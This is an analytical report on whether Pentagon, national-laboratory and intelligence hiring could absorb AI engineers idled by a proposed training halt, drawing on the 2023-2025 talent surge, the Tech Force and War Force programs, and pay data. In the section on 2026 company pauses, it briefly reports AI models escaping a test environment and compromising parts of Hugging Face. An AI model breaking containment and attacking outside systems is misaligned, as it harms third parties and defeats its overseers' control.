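# Defense and intelligence agencies as employers of idled AI engineers

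## Who a training halt would idle, and which government jobs are in question

A training halt is an agreed stop, binding on states, to AI training above a set scale. No such halt is in force, but several authors have proposed one, mostly because they fear that companies will build AI systems nobody can control. Frontier training staff, the researchers and engineers who design, run and debug the largest AI training runs, would have the most to lose professionally ("frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day). They would need other work, which military departments, national laboratories and intelligence services might offer. Absorption means the hiring of idled frontier training staff by defense or intelligence bodies, directly or through contractors.

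Whether defense and intelligence agencies could absorb idled AI engineers depends partly on how many posts exist, how fast agencies can fill them and on what terms. Hiring these engineers also raises an arms control problem, because a government that employs people who know how to train frontier models has the staff it would need to cheat on the halt. No training halt has ever happened, so every answer is an inference from recent US hiring drives, pay and clearance rules, and what weapons scientists did after states halted nuclear tests and banned biological weapons.

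### What the staff do, and what a halt would stop

Developers train a frontier model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate worked examples of a task. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. In Unsupervised Learning's *David Luan* (2025), a podcast interview, David Luan, an early research leader at OpenAI who later ran Amazon's artificial general intelligence (AGI) lab, compared these stages to parts of a textbook. He likened pretraining to the exposition, fine-tuning to the sample problems and RL to the open-ended exercises at the back, and credited the comparison to the researcher Andrej Karpathy.

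Less glamorous work supports these stages. Some staff commission and check data from human labelers, which Luan thinks will remain useful for showing a model the basics of a task and for teaching it to tell good from bad where there is no clear right answer. Others build the practice environments for RL. Luan's team at Amazon made simulated versions of accounting software, medical record systems and design programs, and rewarded the model when, for example, it calculated depreciation correctly. Cluster engineers keep giant collections of chips working long enough to finish a training run, and prevent one failed machine from wasting everyone's time. Luan thinks this engineering drove much of the progress, though people gravitate to the algorithms because they seem cool.

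These jobs are hard to separate. In ordinary software, a manager can assign the save button to one person and cloud storage to another. Luan told Heath in an August 2025 interview, *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*, that frontier training doesn't work this way. It produces a single set of weights (the numbers that make up the model), and every choice in pretraining, fine-tuning, RL or speed work interferes with the others, sometimes unpredictably. He would rather have ten of the best people than a hundred middling ones. This is a problem for government recruiters, because a pretraining specialist may be of little use without colleagues who did the other parts.

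A halt would affect some of these jobs more than others. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, the usual measure of a run's size). By the paper's estimate, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that many, so companies had already exceeded the proposed limit. The treaty would also ban or monitor some AI research, which it calls restricted research, including work on better methods for training general-purpose models. These terms would end the big pretraining runs, reinforcement learning (RL) at frontier scale, and most of the research that supports either.

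Much AI work would continue under a halt. Companies could still serve existing models to customers and build narrow products such as diagnostic tools or self-driving cars, and they would still have to secure their systems. Safety research would presumably continue too, since the draft is meant to give that field time, although projects that need to study a new frontier model could not go ahead. A cluster engineer could therefore move from a training cluster to one that answers customers' queries and use much the same skills, but a pretraining researcher would have no similarly close job to move to.

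### How many people

Published estimates of the number of relevant people range from under 150 to tens of thousands, mostly because they cover different groups.

Luan gave the lowest figure. When Heath asked him how many people in the world could conceive and build an entire frontier training run, he said the number he would trust "with a giant dollar amount of compute" was "probably sub-150." He added that about 500 more would be extremely valuable around that core, and agreed that the total was probably under 1,000. This was an off-the-cuff answer about trust from one man who was hiring in that market. It gives a decent idea of how many people could lead such an effort, but is a poor guide to how many are on the payroll.

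Scher and colleagues tried to count the payroll, or something near it. They added up the contributors whom developers credit on six models:

| Model | Developer | Credited contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 470 |
| Gemini 1.5 | Google | 1,135 |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 559 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 199 |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 177 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 168 |
| Total | | 2,708 |

Anthropic and xAI publish no comparable lists, and other companies may have capable staff, so the paper's estimate for the technical staff of top AI companies is "on the order of 5,000." The method is rough. Google's list is more than twice as long as OpenAI's, which may reflect how Google gives credit as much as the size of its team. The three Chinese developers account for 544 of the names, about a fifth, and a US agency will not hire those people. If the same ratio held for the full 5,000, about 4,000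 would work for American companies. The number is probably higher, since the lists leave out Anthropic and xAI, which are both American.

The largest of the three figures comes from a follow-up paper. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) revisits the range in the earlier draft, from those thousands of company staff up to tens of millions (every software engineer and chip-company employee), and calls tens of thousands "a reasonable overall estimate" without making a new count. The estimate covers researchers relevant enough to frontier AI that inspectors might want to monitor them, including people who have never worked on a frontier training run. For a sense of the pool, the earlier draft put attendance at top AI conferences at about 70,000.

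The middle figure is the relevant one for judging whether the agencies could absorb the idled engineers. It covers a few thousand people at American companies whose current work a halt would end or shrink. Most of the tens of thousands would keep their jobs because they do research at universities or build applications that a halt would not affect. Luan's 150 matter because a secret program would try to recruit them first.

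All of these numbers could change. Luan also told Heath that some of the best people in the field had started only three or four years earlier, and that newcomers from physics or quantitative finance become useful very quickly when they work with a few veterans. A government with some veterans on staff could therefore train more people. Scher, however, expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. In that case, companies may have let some of these people go before a halt began, and a covert effort would need fewer of those who remained.

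### What the pauses of 2026 show about idling

It is unclear whether a halt would put these people out of work. The closest precedents, a handful of company pauses in 2026, idled hardly anyone.

In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused some frontier training for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for longer and restarted the largest on August 28. Smaller-scale training continued. Other research and product work did too, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), and the new safeguards "required substantial engineering work." Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) judged that neither OpenAI nor its rival Anthropic was stopping.

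Anthropic had moved more people, and earlier. Its late-August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), describes a reshuffle that began in April, before the summer's incidents. The company redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It also rotated researchers out of pretraining and RL to work on safeguards and security, and set strict criteria that each team had to meet before going back. Most teams had met them by early summer. That spring Anthropic also froze changes to its production RL environments for about a month and asked their owners to test and repair them during that time. When some higher-risk RL stopped again for several weeks after the July incidents, staff built new monitoring for it.

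So a pause of weeks creates work for the same people. But everyone involved expected to resume training, and an employer who expects that has good reason to keep the team together. Amazon is a better example of what happens without that expectation. Luan left in February 2026, and The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab* reports that the company later closed the lab he had run and eliminated "some roles" in its AGI organization.

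A halt of many years would fall between the two. Companies would still earn money from existing models and would need staff to run and protect them, but they would have little reason to keep paying for expertise in the next giant training run. Scher guesses that effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. If headcount fell in proportion, at least nine in ten of the 5,000 would move to other work, though many could stay with their current employer.

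### Three kinds of employer, two ways in

Engineers who did leave could look to three kinds of US government employer. The first is the military departments (the Army, the Navy and the Air Force), along with the Pentagon offices that buy and build technology for them. The second is the national laboratories, such as Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, which are research sites that the government owns but a contractor usually runs and staffs with its own employees. The third is the intelligence services, including the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency. The National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department, but it recruits and vets people as an intelligence agency does.

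Engineers can do this work as government employees or through a contractor. Federal law limits government employees' pay, usually to far less than an AI company offers. A contractor's employees stay on a private payroll while the company sells their work to an agency, so the company largely sets their salaries. AI developers can themselves be contractors, so an engineer at one could move from training commercial models to classified work without changing employer or appearing in a count of new federal hires. The laboratories fall between the two routes because their staff work full time on a government site for a government purpose but are not federal employees.

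### Why absorption might help a halt, or undermine it

The case for giving idled AI engineers government jobs rests on an old worry about weapons experts with no income. Scher and colleagues point to the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work so that they would not take their knowledge elsewhere. A state job does something similar for an AI engineer by providing a salary and a reason to stay in the country. The employer also knows where the engineer is, which is somewhat useful because the draft agreement would have authorities track where former researchers work.

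The center is an imperfect precedent for absorbing idled AI engineers into defense and intelligence agencies, though, because it paid scientists to do civilian research and did not move them into another branch of the weapons establishment. A closer match is Project Overcast, which the same paper also cites, in which the United States hired German rocket engineers after the Second World War. Overcast kept those engineers from working for a rival and also gave the United States a missile program staffed by experts.

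A covert program is training or research that breaks the halt and is hidden from the other parties, while an exempted program is one that the agreement permits, or shields from inspection, on national-security grounds. Defense and intelligence bodies are well suited to both because they already have secure sites, cleared staff and a practice of keeping work secret, even from colleagues. Scher and colleagues concede that states may be unable to gather intelligence on efforts inside a rival's military facilities, and Scher lists a secret state project, a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, among the three main threats that his verification measures must address.

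This problem is worse because, according to Luan, a tiny team with a lot of compute can build a frontier lab. Suppose the agencies hired 300 of some 4,000 idled Americans. That would fail as a jobs program, since more than nine in ten would still have to find work elsewhere. But those 300 could be plenty to staff a covert program if they included enough of the people whom Luan would trust to lead a run.

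They would still need chips, and inspectors are much more likely to find a large data center than to learn what a few hundred people are thinking about. But small-scale research needs very little hardware. Scher cites Barnett's finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models took less computing power than eight H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, can provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

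A government might hire these people for innocent reasons and still worry the other parties. If a former head of pretraining takes a job at a secure weapons laboratory, the Chinese government cannot easily confirm that she is only working on logistics software.

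## The US AI talent surge of 2023 to 2025

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI that launched a hiring drive called the National AI Talent Surge. Agencies published counts of the people they hired, so the drive is a useful test of how quickly the US government can hire AI specialists when a president makes it a priority. It also shows how long such jobs last, since most of the recruits had apparently lost theirs within 18 months of the order.

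### What Biden ordered

Section 10.2 of the order, available in full on govinfo, the government's document archive, contains the hiring provisions. Biden gave two White House offices 45 days to identify the kinds of AI staff that agencies needed most and decide how to hire them faster. His deputy chief of staff for policy also had 45 days to convene a task force to speed up and track the hiring. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central human resources office, had deadlines of 60 to 180 days to review hiring rules, advise agencies on pay and recruit for several agencies at once.

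Biden dealt with defense hiring partly on a separate track. He asked the Secretary of Defense to report within 180 days on gaps in AI talent for national defense. Most of the topics he listed concerned noncitizens, such as how defense laboratories could hire them and give them access to classified information. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force had no seat reserved for the Pentagon or an intelligence agency. Its April 2024 report to the president, *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government*, lists members from OPM, the government's technology services office, the president's personnel office, and three councils of agencies' human resources, data and AI chiefs. Defense and intelligence officials belonged to the council of AI chiefs, so they were represented indirectly.

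The surge relied on a few hiring tools. Ordinary federal hiring takes about 100 days, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*. Agencies normally rate and rank applicants for civil service jobs, but direct-hire authority lets them skip that step. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) granted this authority in December 2023 for AI work in jobs such as computer scientist, IT specialist and program analyst. The Government Accountability Office's audit for Congress, *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024), reports that the authority covers grades 9 to 15 of the General Schedule, the standard federal pay scale, and runs to the end of 2028 unless OPM ends it sooner. Agencies used it in about 30 percent of their AI job postings. OPM also allowed excepted-service appointments, which let agencies hire temporary staff for up to four years and adjust the usual qualifications.

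Three existing programs also recruited technologists. The US Digital Service hired senior ones into the White House to help other agencies, the Presidential Innovation Fellows placed senior people in agencies for a year, and the US Digital Corps gave early-career technologists a two-year fellowship that led to a permanent job. A single website, ai.gov/apply, directed people to all of these openings. Some agencies made tentative offers on the spot at online job fairs.

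GAO checked 13 of the order's management and hiring requirements and judged that officials had fully implemented all of them by June 2024. This does not show that agencies had the staff they wanted. One requirement was for OPM to "consider" temporary appointments and another was to issue guidance on pay, and OPM could satisfy either with a memo.

### The numbers

In the month after the order, AI applications to the tech programs rose by an average of 288 percent over earlier periods, according to the Task Force. The increases ranged from 176 percent at the Digital Corps to 2,325 percent at the Digital Service. The Digital Service counted 507 applicants with AI or related skills, so if both figures cover the same people, it had only about 20 such applicants in the earlier period. The Innovation Fellows and the Digital Corps received more than 2,500 applications for AI-related posts in two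 weeks, and planned to fill 86 such posts in all of 2024.

Far fewer people got jobs. The Task Force gave the first count. Two fact sheets followed, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) in July and the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) on the order's first anniversary:

| Date | Hires so far | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| March 31, 2024 | over 172 | "AI and AI-enabling" hires: over 150 by agencies directly, 22 through the tech programs |
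| July 26, 2024 | over 200 | Surge hires for national security and other missions |
| October 30, 2024 | over 250 | "AI practitioners" |

OPM (2024) repeated the last figure in November.

Hiring seems to have slowed, though any trend is rough because the counts are rounded and their labels change. Agencies and programs brought in about 172 people in the first five months and about 80 in the next seven. The Task Force had expected the tech programs alone to add 72 between April and August. If they did, the agencies themselves recruited almost nobody after March. Alternatively, the White House may have used "AI practitioners" for a narrower group that left out some of the earlier hires, but the fact sheet doesn't define the term.

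Agencies outside the Pentagon planned to hire over 500 more people by the end of September 2025, roughly fiscal year 2025, and told the Task Force that they needed another 350. That would have roughly doubled the first year's pace. Biden left office less than five months into the period.

### Who the hires were

The "AI and AI-enabling" category covers anyone whose main duties are important for "successful and responsible AI outcomes." The Task Force's list starts with data scientists and computer scientists who build and test models, and software engineers who build systems to train and run them. It also includes product managers, lawyers, civil rights specialists, technical recruiters, and economists and sociologists who study the effects of AI, so someone counted as an AI hire did not necessarily build AI.

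Most of the work officials described was very different from training frontier models. In July 2024, Government Executive's *Agencies get creative to recruit AI experts* reported that the recruits would generally help agencies write AI policy and work out how to use the technology. Others worked on reducing Social Security wait times, simplifying tax filing and helping veterans track their medical care. The Department of Homeland Security's AI Corps planned to hire 50 technologists for more security-related work, such as border security, air travel and cyber defense, and had brought in over 30 by October 2024.

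The published counts do not show how many recruits went to defense or intelligence bodies; the July fact sheet combines national security hires with all the others. The counts also do not show how many recruits had trained a large model. Some may have, but the number was probably tiny, because few people in the world have run a frontier training run and companies were paying them so much in 2024. The White House's priority skills included building and testing prototype models, but someone can do that on a few chips without having run a giant cluster.

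The Pentagon's hiring plans were much larger. A footnote in the Task Force report puts them at over 2,500 AI and AI-enabling hires by fiscal 2024 and over 9,000 by fiscal 2025. Nextgov/FCW's *Here's how the government's AI and tech hiring surge is going* treats these as separate yearly targets, though the footnote could also mean a running total. Either way, the Pentagon planned to hire more than twice as many people as the roughly 4,000 frontier staff at American companies. This is weak evidence that it had thousands of posts suitable for people who train frontier models, because a category with 9,000 openings must consist largely of ordinary data and software jobs. The White House's later fact sheets also don't show how many of the openings the Pentagon filled.

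### The cuts of 2025

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. His budget office kept some of what Biden had built, including the chief AI officers, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*. The people recruited during the surge fared much worse.

In February the administration began mass firings of probationary employees, who are usually in their first year or so and are easier to dismiss. Fortune (2025) reported that 220,000 federal workers had less than a year in the job as of March 2024, the latest data available. The surge's recruits were especially exposed because nearly all of them were new. Some held fellowships or temporary appointments, which had helped agencies hire quickly but gave employees little protection.

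Bennett reported in *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* (April 2025) that, according to several former officials, the new administration had quickly pushed out most of the surge's hires. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, fired hundreds of recent technology hires who were on probation or fixed terms. Others lost their jobs when Musk's team took over the Digital Service and eliminated 18F, a technology office that had helped build the tax agency's free filing program.

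Bennett's only figure for how many stayed comes from Angelica Quirarte, a recruiter who had helped hire about 250 AI experts. She estimated that about 10 percent of them, or some 25 people, still worked for the federal government. The White House didn't respond to Bennett's questions. GAO was still examining the firings of probationary employees in early 2026, so there was no official count to check her estimate against. The exact share may be off, since it is one person's estimate and Quirarte had resigned unhappily after 23 days under Trump, but the other officials' accounts also suggest that few of the experts remained.

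The cuts also threatened the US AI Safety Institute, which tested leading developers' new models before release and was the office that frontier staff would have found most familiar. *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier, 2025) discussed a plan to dismiss 497 probationary employees at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which housed the institute. According to Brookings' *How many people can the federal government lose before it crashes*, officials also fired 350 of the roughly 1,800 federal employees at the agency that looks after the nuclear arsenal on February 13, then reversed most of those firings within days.

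The AI recruits were a tiny part of the exodus from the federal workforce. Fortune (2026) counted 386,826 departures between January 2025 and January 2026, only about 17,000 of them through formal layoffs. Yet the administration wanted AI staff throughout. In April 2025, Trump's budget director told agencies to recruit people with experience designing, deploying and scaling AI systems. That December, OPM announced Tech Force, a plan to hire about 1,000 technologists a year.

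An idled engineer offered a government job during a training halt would have good reason to ask whether it would last past the next election. The other parties to the agreement would have reason to ask too, since the job keeps her skills out of the wrong hands only while she has it.

### Why so few hires

Many people who worked on the surge blame the hiring process for the small number of hires. *Government AI Hire, Use, Buy (HUB) Roundtable Series* (Hague, Oxenstierna and Oschinski, 2025) summarizes a private discussion held in August 2024 among people who work on the problem. One participant said that plenty of talented technologists wanted government jobs but many dropped out because hiring took so long, and the others quickly agreed. Jennifer Anastasoff, who helped found the Digital Service, told *Government Executive* that people want to join but can't decipher the job descriptions or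 are put off by the wait. Two months after the roundtable, a federal technology job fair had 2,000 registered attendees and about 3,400 more on a waiting list.

That evidence is decent but incomplete, because applying takes little effort and a long waiting list shows interest rather than qualifications. Funding also limited hiring, since agencies can't fill unfunded posts however quickly they hire. The Task Force asked Congress to fund more AI posts and to lift a legal cap on the fund that supported the Innovation Fellows and the Digital Corps.

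The surge mostly recruited people other than frontier AI engineers, which is a more serious problem for anyone planning for a halt. It took place during a boom, when the staff of frontier developers could choose among extraordinary offers, and the Task Force admitted that government could not match private pay for technical roles. A rush of applications from data analysts and product managers is therefore weak evidence of whether a pretraining researcher would take a federal job. A halt would also change that researcher's options. The coalition behind the job fairs began its work after the tech layoffs of 2023, and its first four fairs drew nearly 4,700 people. At the roundtable, one participant urged agencies to be ready to hire whenever tech companies made large layoffs or AI went through a slump, and a halt could cause both at once.

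The surge is a poor guide to who would apply during a halt, but a better guide to how fast agencies could process them, because frontier engineers would go through many of the same personnel offices as everyone else. At 250 hires a year, agencies would need 16 years to take on 4,000 people. It could take less time in a real halt, which would probably bring emergency money and looser rules, and the Pentagon could hire on a larger scale. But the surge already had a presidential order and special hiring authority behind it, and agencies would have to hire many times faster to absorb even half of the idled staff in two years.

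Suitable work would be scarce too. According to Hague and colleagues, some participants complained that agencies often steered people hired to build advanced AI tools into general IT work. When the Task Force surveyed 161 federal employees at 36 agencies, about half reported that they lacked the data, software or computing power to build, test or audit AI. A pretraining researcher at such an agency would have few chances to use her main skills.

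## Tech Force and War Force, 2025 to 2026

The Trump administration launched the US Tech Force, a technology hiring drive, on December 15, 2025, ten months after it began the mass firings in which many of the talent surge's recruits lost their jobs. The target is about 1,000 recruits a year, four times as many as the surge hired in its first year. About 500 had started work by mid-November 2026. In June 2026 the Pentagon added its own campaign, War Force, whose job posting describes in some detail what the military wants from engineers with AI skills.

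### How Tech Force works

Most recruits are early in their careers and sign up for two years. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year*, agencies have received résumés from recent graduates and people with a few years of experience, and the first recruit to start had left college the year before. They still enter at GS-14, the second-highest grade of the General Schedule, because the program's managers want to compete with private-sector pay. A person familiar with the program told Nextgov/FCW that the applicants lack the experience normally expected at that grade.

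OPM listed more than a dozen departments and agencies that would take recruits, including Treasury, Energy, Homeland Security and the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. Much of the work is updating old government computer systems. According to LawAI, the listed projects include AI implementation, application development, data modernization and online services, but not evaluation of frontier models. LawAI thinks evaluation would fit the program and might attract better candidates, since engineers can rarely do it for national security purposes outside government.

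OPM advertises the jobs, tests the applicants and puts those who pass on a shared certificate, a list from which any participating agency can hire. Agencies then interview candidates, make offers, run background checks and pay the salaries from their own budgets. They hire under Schedule A, which lets them skip rating and ranking, as direct-hire authority did during the surge. FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies* reported that OPM had circulated three lists by mid-April 2026, with 353 candidates for software engineering, 201 for data science and 163 others, including product managers.

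Twenty-nine technology companies signed up as partners at the launch, and MeriTalk's *OPM Expands Tech Force With 9 New Industry Partners* put the total at 37 in June. They include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, but not Anthropic. The partners provide training, help recruits find private-sector jobs afterward and nominate some of their own employees to manage Tech Force teams.

Those managers take unpaid leave from their companies. Many hold stock they will not fully own for several more years, and federal conflict-of-interest rules could have forced them to give it up. In March 2026 the Justice Department approved a plan that lets them keep it, which worried some ethics experts. LawAI had already warned that uncertainty over such stock could deter senior candidates, and that ethics offices might still have to examine each case.

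An idled frontier engineer would find such a loan more attractive than the standard fellowship, because she could keep her stock and perhaps her place at the company. Very few people have used it so far. In late May the program's director, Kevin Hennecken, described a pool of "15 plus" candidates for these management jobs, none of whom had started, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program*. A long halt would make the arrangement less useful, since the company might have no training job for her to return to.

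### From 10 recruits to 500

Scott Kupor, the head of OPM, had hoped to fill the class of 1,000 as early as the end of March 2026. In late May Hennecken reported 180 to 200 hires, of whom only 10 had started work. He expected the number at work to pass 100 the following month, but in June it was about 60.

Hiring sped up after that. On November 17, Kupor put the number at "just about 500 engineers," according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Eight days later, a White House press release gave the figure as "nearly 500," according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. Hennecken's revised goal had been 300 to 500 by the end of the summer, so the program may have met it or come close. But OPM had originally planned to reach the full 1,000 by September.

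Neither count breaks the 500 down by agency, so it is unclear how many work in defense. Treasury seems to have taken a large share. Its chief information officer, Sam Corcos, claimed in April to have "already recruited over 100 people" from the program, when the government-wide total was still below about 200, though he may have been counting offers. In November another Treasury official said the department "has leaned in very heavily on Tech Force," FedScoop's *After broad workforce cuts, Treasury unit looks to add new IT talent* reported. The department had lost nearly 2,200 IT managers since January 2025.

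A lack of applicants does not explain the slow start. *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions* (Kupor, 2026) told agencies on June 2 that 1,829 qualified technology candidates from Tech Force and some other programs were available to hire immediately. That was about 30 times the number of Tech Force recruits who were at work that month. During a halt, a few thousand more qualified applicants could therefore end up waiting too.

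### LawAI's warnings and OPM's replies

LawAI had foreseen much of the trouble in early 2026. Its main concern was that OPM would choose the candidates, but other agencies would have to hire, onboard and pay them without dedicated funding from Congress. The Presidential Management Fellows program had worked in much the same way. OPM picked the finalists (825 for the class of 2024), and agencies decided whom to interview. In the ten years before the program closed in 2025, an average of about half the finalists never got a federal job. Agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, and some finalists probably took other jobs while they waited.

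Earlier shared lists ran into similar problems. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End*, agencies would ask for candidates, wait for OPM or another agency to run an expensive recruitment drive, and then hire slowly or find that their needs had changed. A 2024 White House memo told agencies to check existing lists before they advertised new jobs, but they mostly didn't.

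Kupor gave a similar explanation for the delay, telling Nextgov/FCW that federal hiring is a "heavyweight process" and that agencies aren't used to choosing from a central list. Some personnel officials were also unsure whether they had to give priority to laid-off federal employees, a rule that doesn't apply to Tech Force. OPM has responded by getting agencies' personnel chiefs and senior political appointees to work more closely together so that they can settle such questions faster. Eric Sidle, the chief information officer at the housing department, defended OPM, saying that agency personnel offices were juggling Tech Force with other priorities. He said he would hire 50 to 100 of the candidates if he could.

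LawAI also worried that agencies would waste time competing for the same people. It suggested a matching system like the one that assigns medical graduates to hospitals, in which both sides rank their preferences. It also recommended interim security clearances, which let people start work before investigators finish. Kupor replied that agencies had promised to process clearances as efficiently as possible, though recruits would go through the normal channels.

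Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, said in June that onboarding took too long even after Tech Force had supplied a candidate. In August Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security review program for cloud services, wrote in a post that the legal preference for veterans had made Tech Force hiring difficult. His agency temporarily put him on leave over the post. An OPM spokesperson told FedScoop in November that agencies were "hungry for this talent" and that Tech Force would reach its goal.

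The headcount has doubled twice since June. This suggests that Kupor was at least partly right to blame unfamiliarity, which agencies can overcome with practice. A lack of dedicated money also held back the surge, and that is harder to fix from within OPM.

### War Force

The Pentagon and OPM announced War Force, a branch of Tech Force, on June 30, 2026. News reports described a plan to hire hundreds of engineers. But in its announcement, *War Force to Recruit Top Engineers to Enhance American Military Technological Dominance*, OPM promised only a campaign to attract "hundreds of highly qualified applicants," so the number of jobs could be much smaller.

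The jobs are for "forward deployed engineers," a software-industry term for engineers who work alongside their customers. Here the customers are military staff, and OPM says the engineers will work "down to the unit level." They enter at GS-14 for two years, and the department can extend their terms to four. They have no right to another federal job afterward. Applicants had to be US citizens who could obtain and keep a Secret or Top Secret clearance, although the posting on USAJOBS, the government's recruitment site, is also open to US nationals and leaves the clearance requirement to the hiring agency.

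To apply, candidates submitted a résumé of no more than two pages, then took an online test of general skills and a 90-minute coding test. Those who passed went on to a résumé review and an interview. Veterans who passed every stage ranked ahead of other candidates.

Most of the duties would be familiar to any experienced software engineer. Recruits connect software from different teams and improve the automated systems that test and release new code. They also review colleagues' designs and write code that sets up servers, instead of configuring each one by hand. The required technical skills are programming and algorithms, understanding what users need, and debugging. Experience deploying AI models counted, but so did experience with data pipelines or automation tools, and candidates did not need to have trained a model.

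The announcement mentions "frontier AI" as something for engineers to deploy and integrate. A recruit might, for example, connect an existing language model to a unit's maintenance records, restrict which files it can read, and fix the connection when an update breaks it. If the model reads the records poorly, she can change its instructions or the surrounding software, or ask for a different model. A frontier training team would instead try to train a better model, using different data or a different training method and a great deal of computing power.

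Cluster engineers would adapt easily. So would people who build reinforcement learning environments, because they know how to connect models to office software. A good programmer with a few years of experience could do the job as well as a pretraining researcher, so the Pentagon would gain little from the researcher's background.

That mismatch is fairly reassuring for arms control. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models, so War Force work could continue under a halt, and an engineer in a military unit would not need a training cluster to do it. But the job title alone would not reassure another government much because, according to the shared posting, actual duties may differ by agency.

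The November counts don't include a separate figure for War Force. Kupor seems satisfied with the approach, since he told the same audience that OPM planned more campaigns for individual departments.

### The losses at the Pentagon

War Force is recruiting for a department that has been shrinking quickly. The Defense Department's civilian workforce fell nearly 11 percent, from 778,188 in December 2024 to 695,248 in January 2026, according to GAO figures reported by Military Times. The department lost 24,366 technical employees by the end of fiscal 2025 and another 2,787 in the following quarter. "Technical" is a broad category in federal statistics, so the more relevant figure is probably the roughly 7,600 IT workers who reportedly left. If all 500 Tech Force recruits had gone to the Pentagon, they would have replaced about one in 15 of those IT workers.

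Five thousand AI engineers would fill only about 6 percent of the gap left by these losses, but the department may have less room than that suggests because many of the old posts may no longer exist. In a March 2025 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned for fewer civilian positions, with automation replacing some of the work and more resources going to the areas the department needed most. AI engineering might well be one of those areas, but someone would still have to create the jobs.

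### How long it would take to place 5,000 people

Scher and colleagues estimate that top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. The pace of these drives gives a rough idea of how long agencies would need to hire them.

| Pace | People a year | Years to place 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Talent surge, first year | 250 | 20 |
| Tech Force hires, launch to late May 2026 | about 400 | about 12 |
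| Tech Force recruits at work, launch to mid-November 2026 | about 540 | about 9 |

The second row extends the rate of 180 to 200 hires in about five and a half months to a full year. The third does the same with 500 people in eleven months, counting only those who had started work. Since June, Tech Force has been faster than in either row, with about 440 people starting in roughly five months. That rate, about 1,000 a year, would bring the time down to five years. But agencies had already hired many of those people by May and were working through a backlog, so the rate may not last.

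These figures assume that every idled engineer wants a government job and qualifies for one, that suitable posts exist, and that the agencies hire nobody else through the same programs. At the November pace, hiring the roughly 4,000 who work at American companies would take a little over seven years, before subtracting those who aren't US citizens.

The calculation also assumes that nobody leaves, but Tech Force terms last two years. At 540 recruits a year, the staff would level off at about 1,100, or about 2,200 if every recruit stayed for the maximum of four years. Tech Force could therefore never employ all 5,000 at once at its current pace. Agencies would have to move people into permanent jobs. LawAI recommends letting those who finish their terms apply for such jobs without competing against the general public, as former Peace Corps volunteers already can.

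A government that made this hiring a priority might still move much faster. A recent example is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that protects federal networks, which had lost nearly 1,000 employees under Trump. In June 2026 it was extending nearly 200 job offers in a single month, according to Federal News Network's *CISA chief details hiring progress, AI BOD* (2026). MeriTalk reported that by late November CISA had added more than 200 people and planned to hire over 400 more in the coming months, and that the White House had waived the agency's hiring limits.

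If most of those 200 were people who received offers in June, one agency took on almost as many people in under six months as Tech Force placed across the whole government in an average six months. Ten agencies hiring at that rate could hire 4,000 people in about a year. That estimate is optimistic because CISA was refilling depleted teams and already knew what it wanted cybersecurity staff to do. The Pentagon would first have to decide what work to give several hundred people who know how to train models it may no longer train.

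Clearances can also take days instead of months when staff know that the White House or the head of their agency cares about a case, according to LawAI. It doubts that agencies could keep up that speed for long without more people to process the cases. Agencies could plausibly process a few hundred urgent hires this way, and those might include most of the people a covert program would want. The other several thousand would probably wait much longer.

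## Pay: one engineer's offer worked through

Fast processing helps only if people accept the offers. Suppose a training halt idles an American who works on pretraining at OpenAI in San Francisco, and the Pentagon offers her a job in Washington. This example uses actual 2026 pay scales.

### What she earns now

Her pay consists of a salary, an occasional bonus and company stock, which is by far the largest part. OpenAI's stock compensation averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across a staff of roughly 4,000, according to Fortune (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. That is about 34 times what major technology companies typically paid before they went public, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*.

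The average may be quite different from what any one engineer gets. A few enormous grants could pull it well above what most employees get, but it also includes lawyers and recruiters, who probably get less stock than researchers and so bring it down. The stock was in a private company, so employees couldn't spend it until they found a way to sell.

Salaries are easier to determine because California makes employers publish ranges. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic commonly advertised salaries of $300,000 to $450,000 for research engineers. If the engineer's salary is $350,000 and she receives the average amount of stock and no bonus, she makes $1.85 million a year. With a third as much stock, she would make $850,000.

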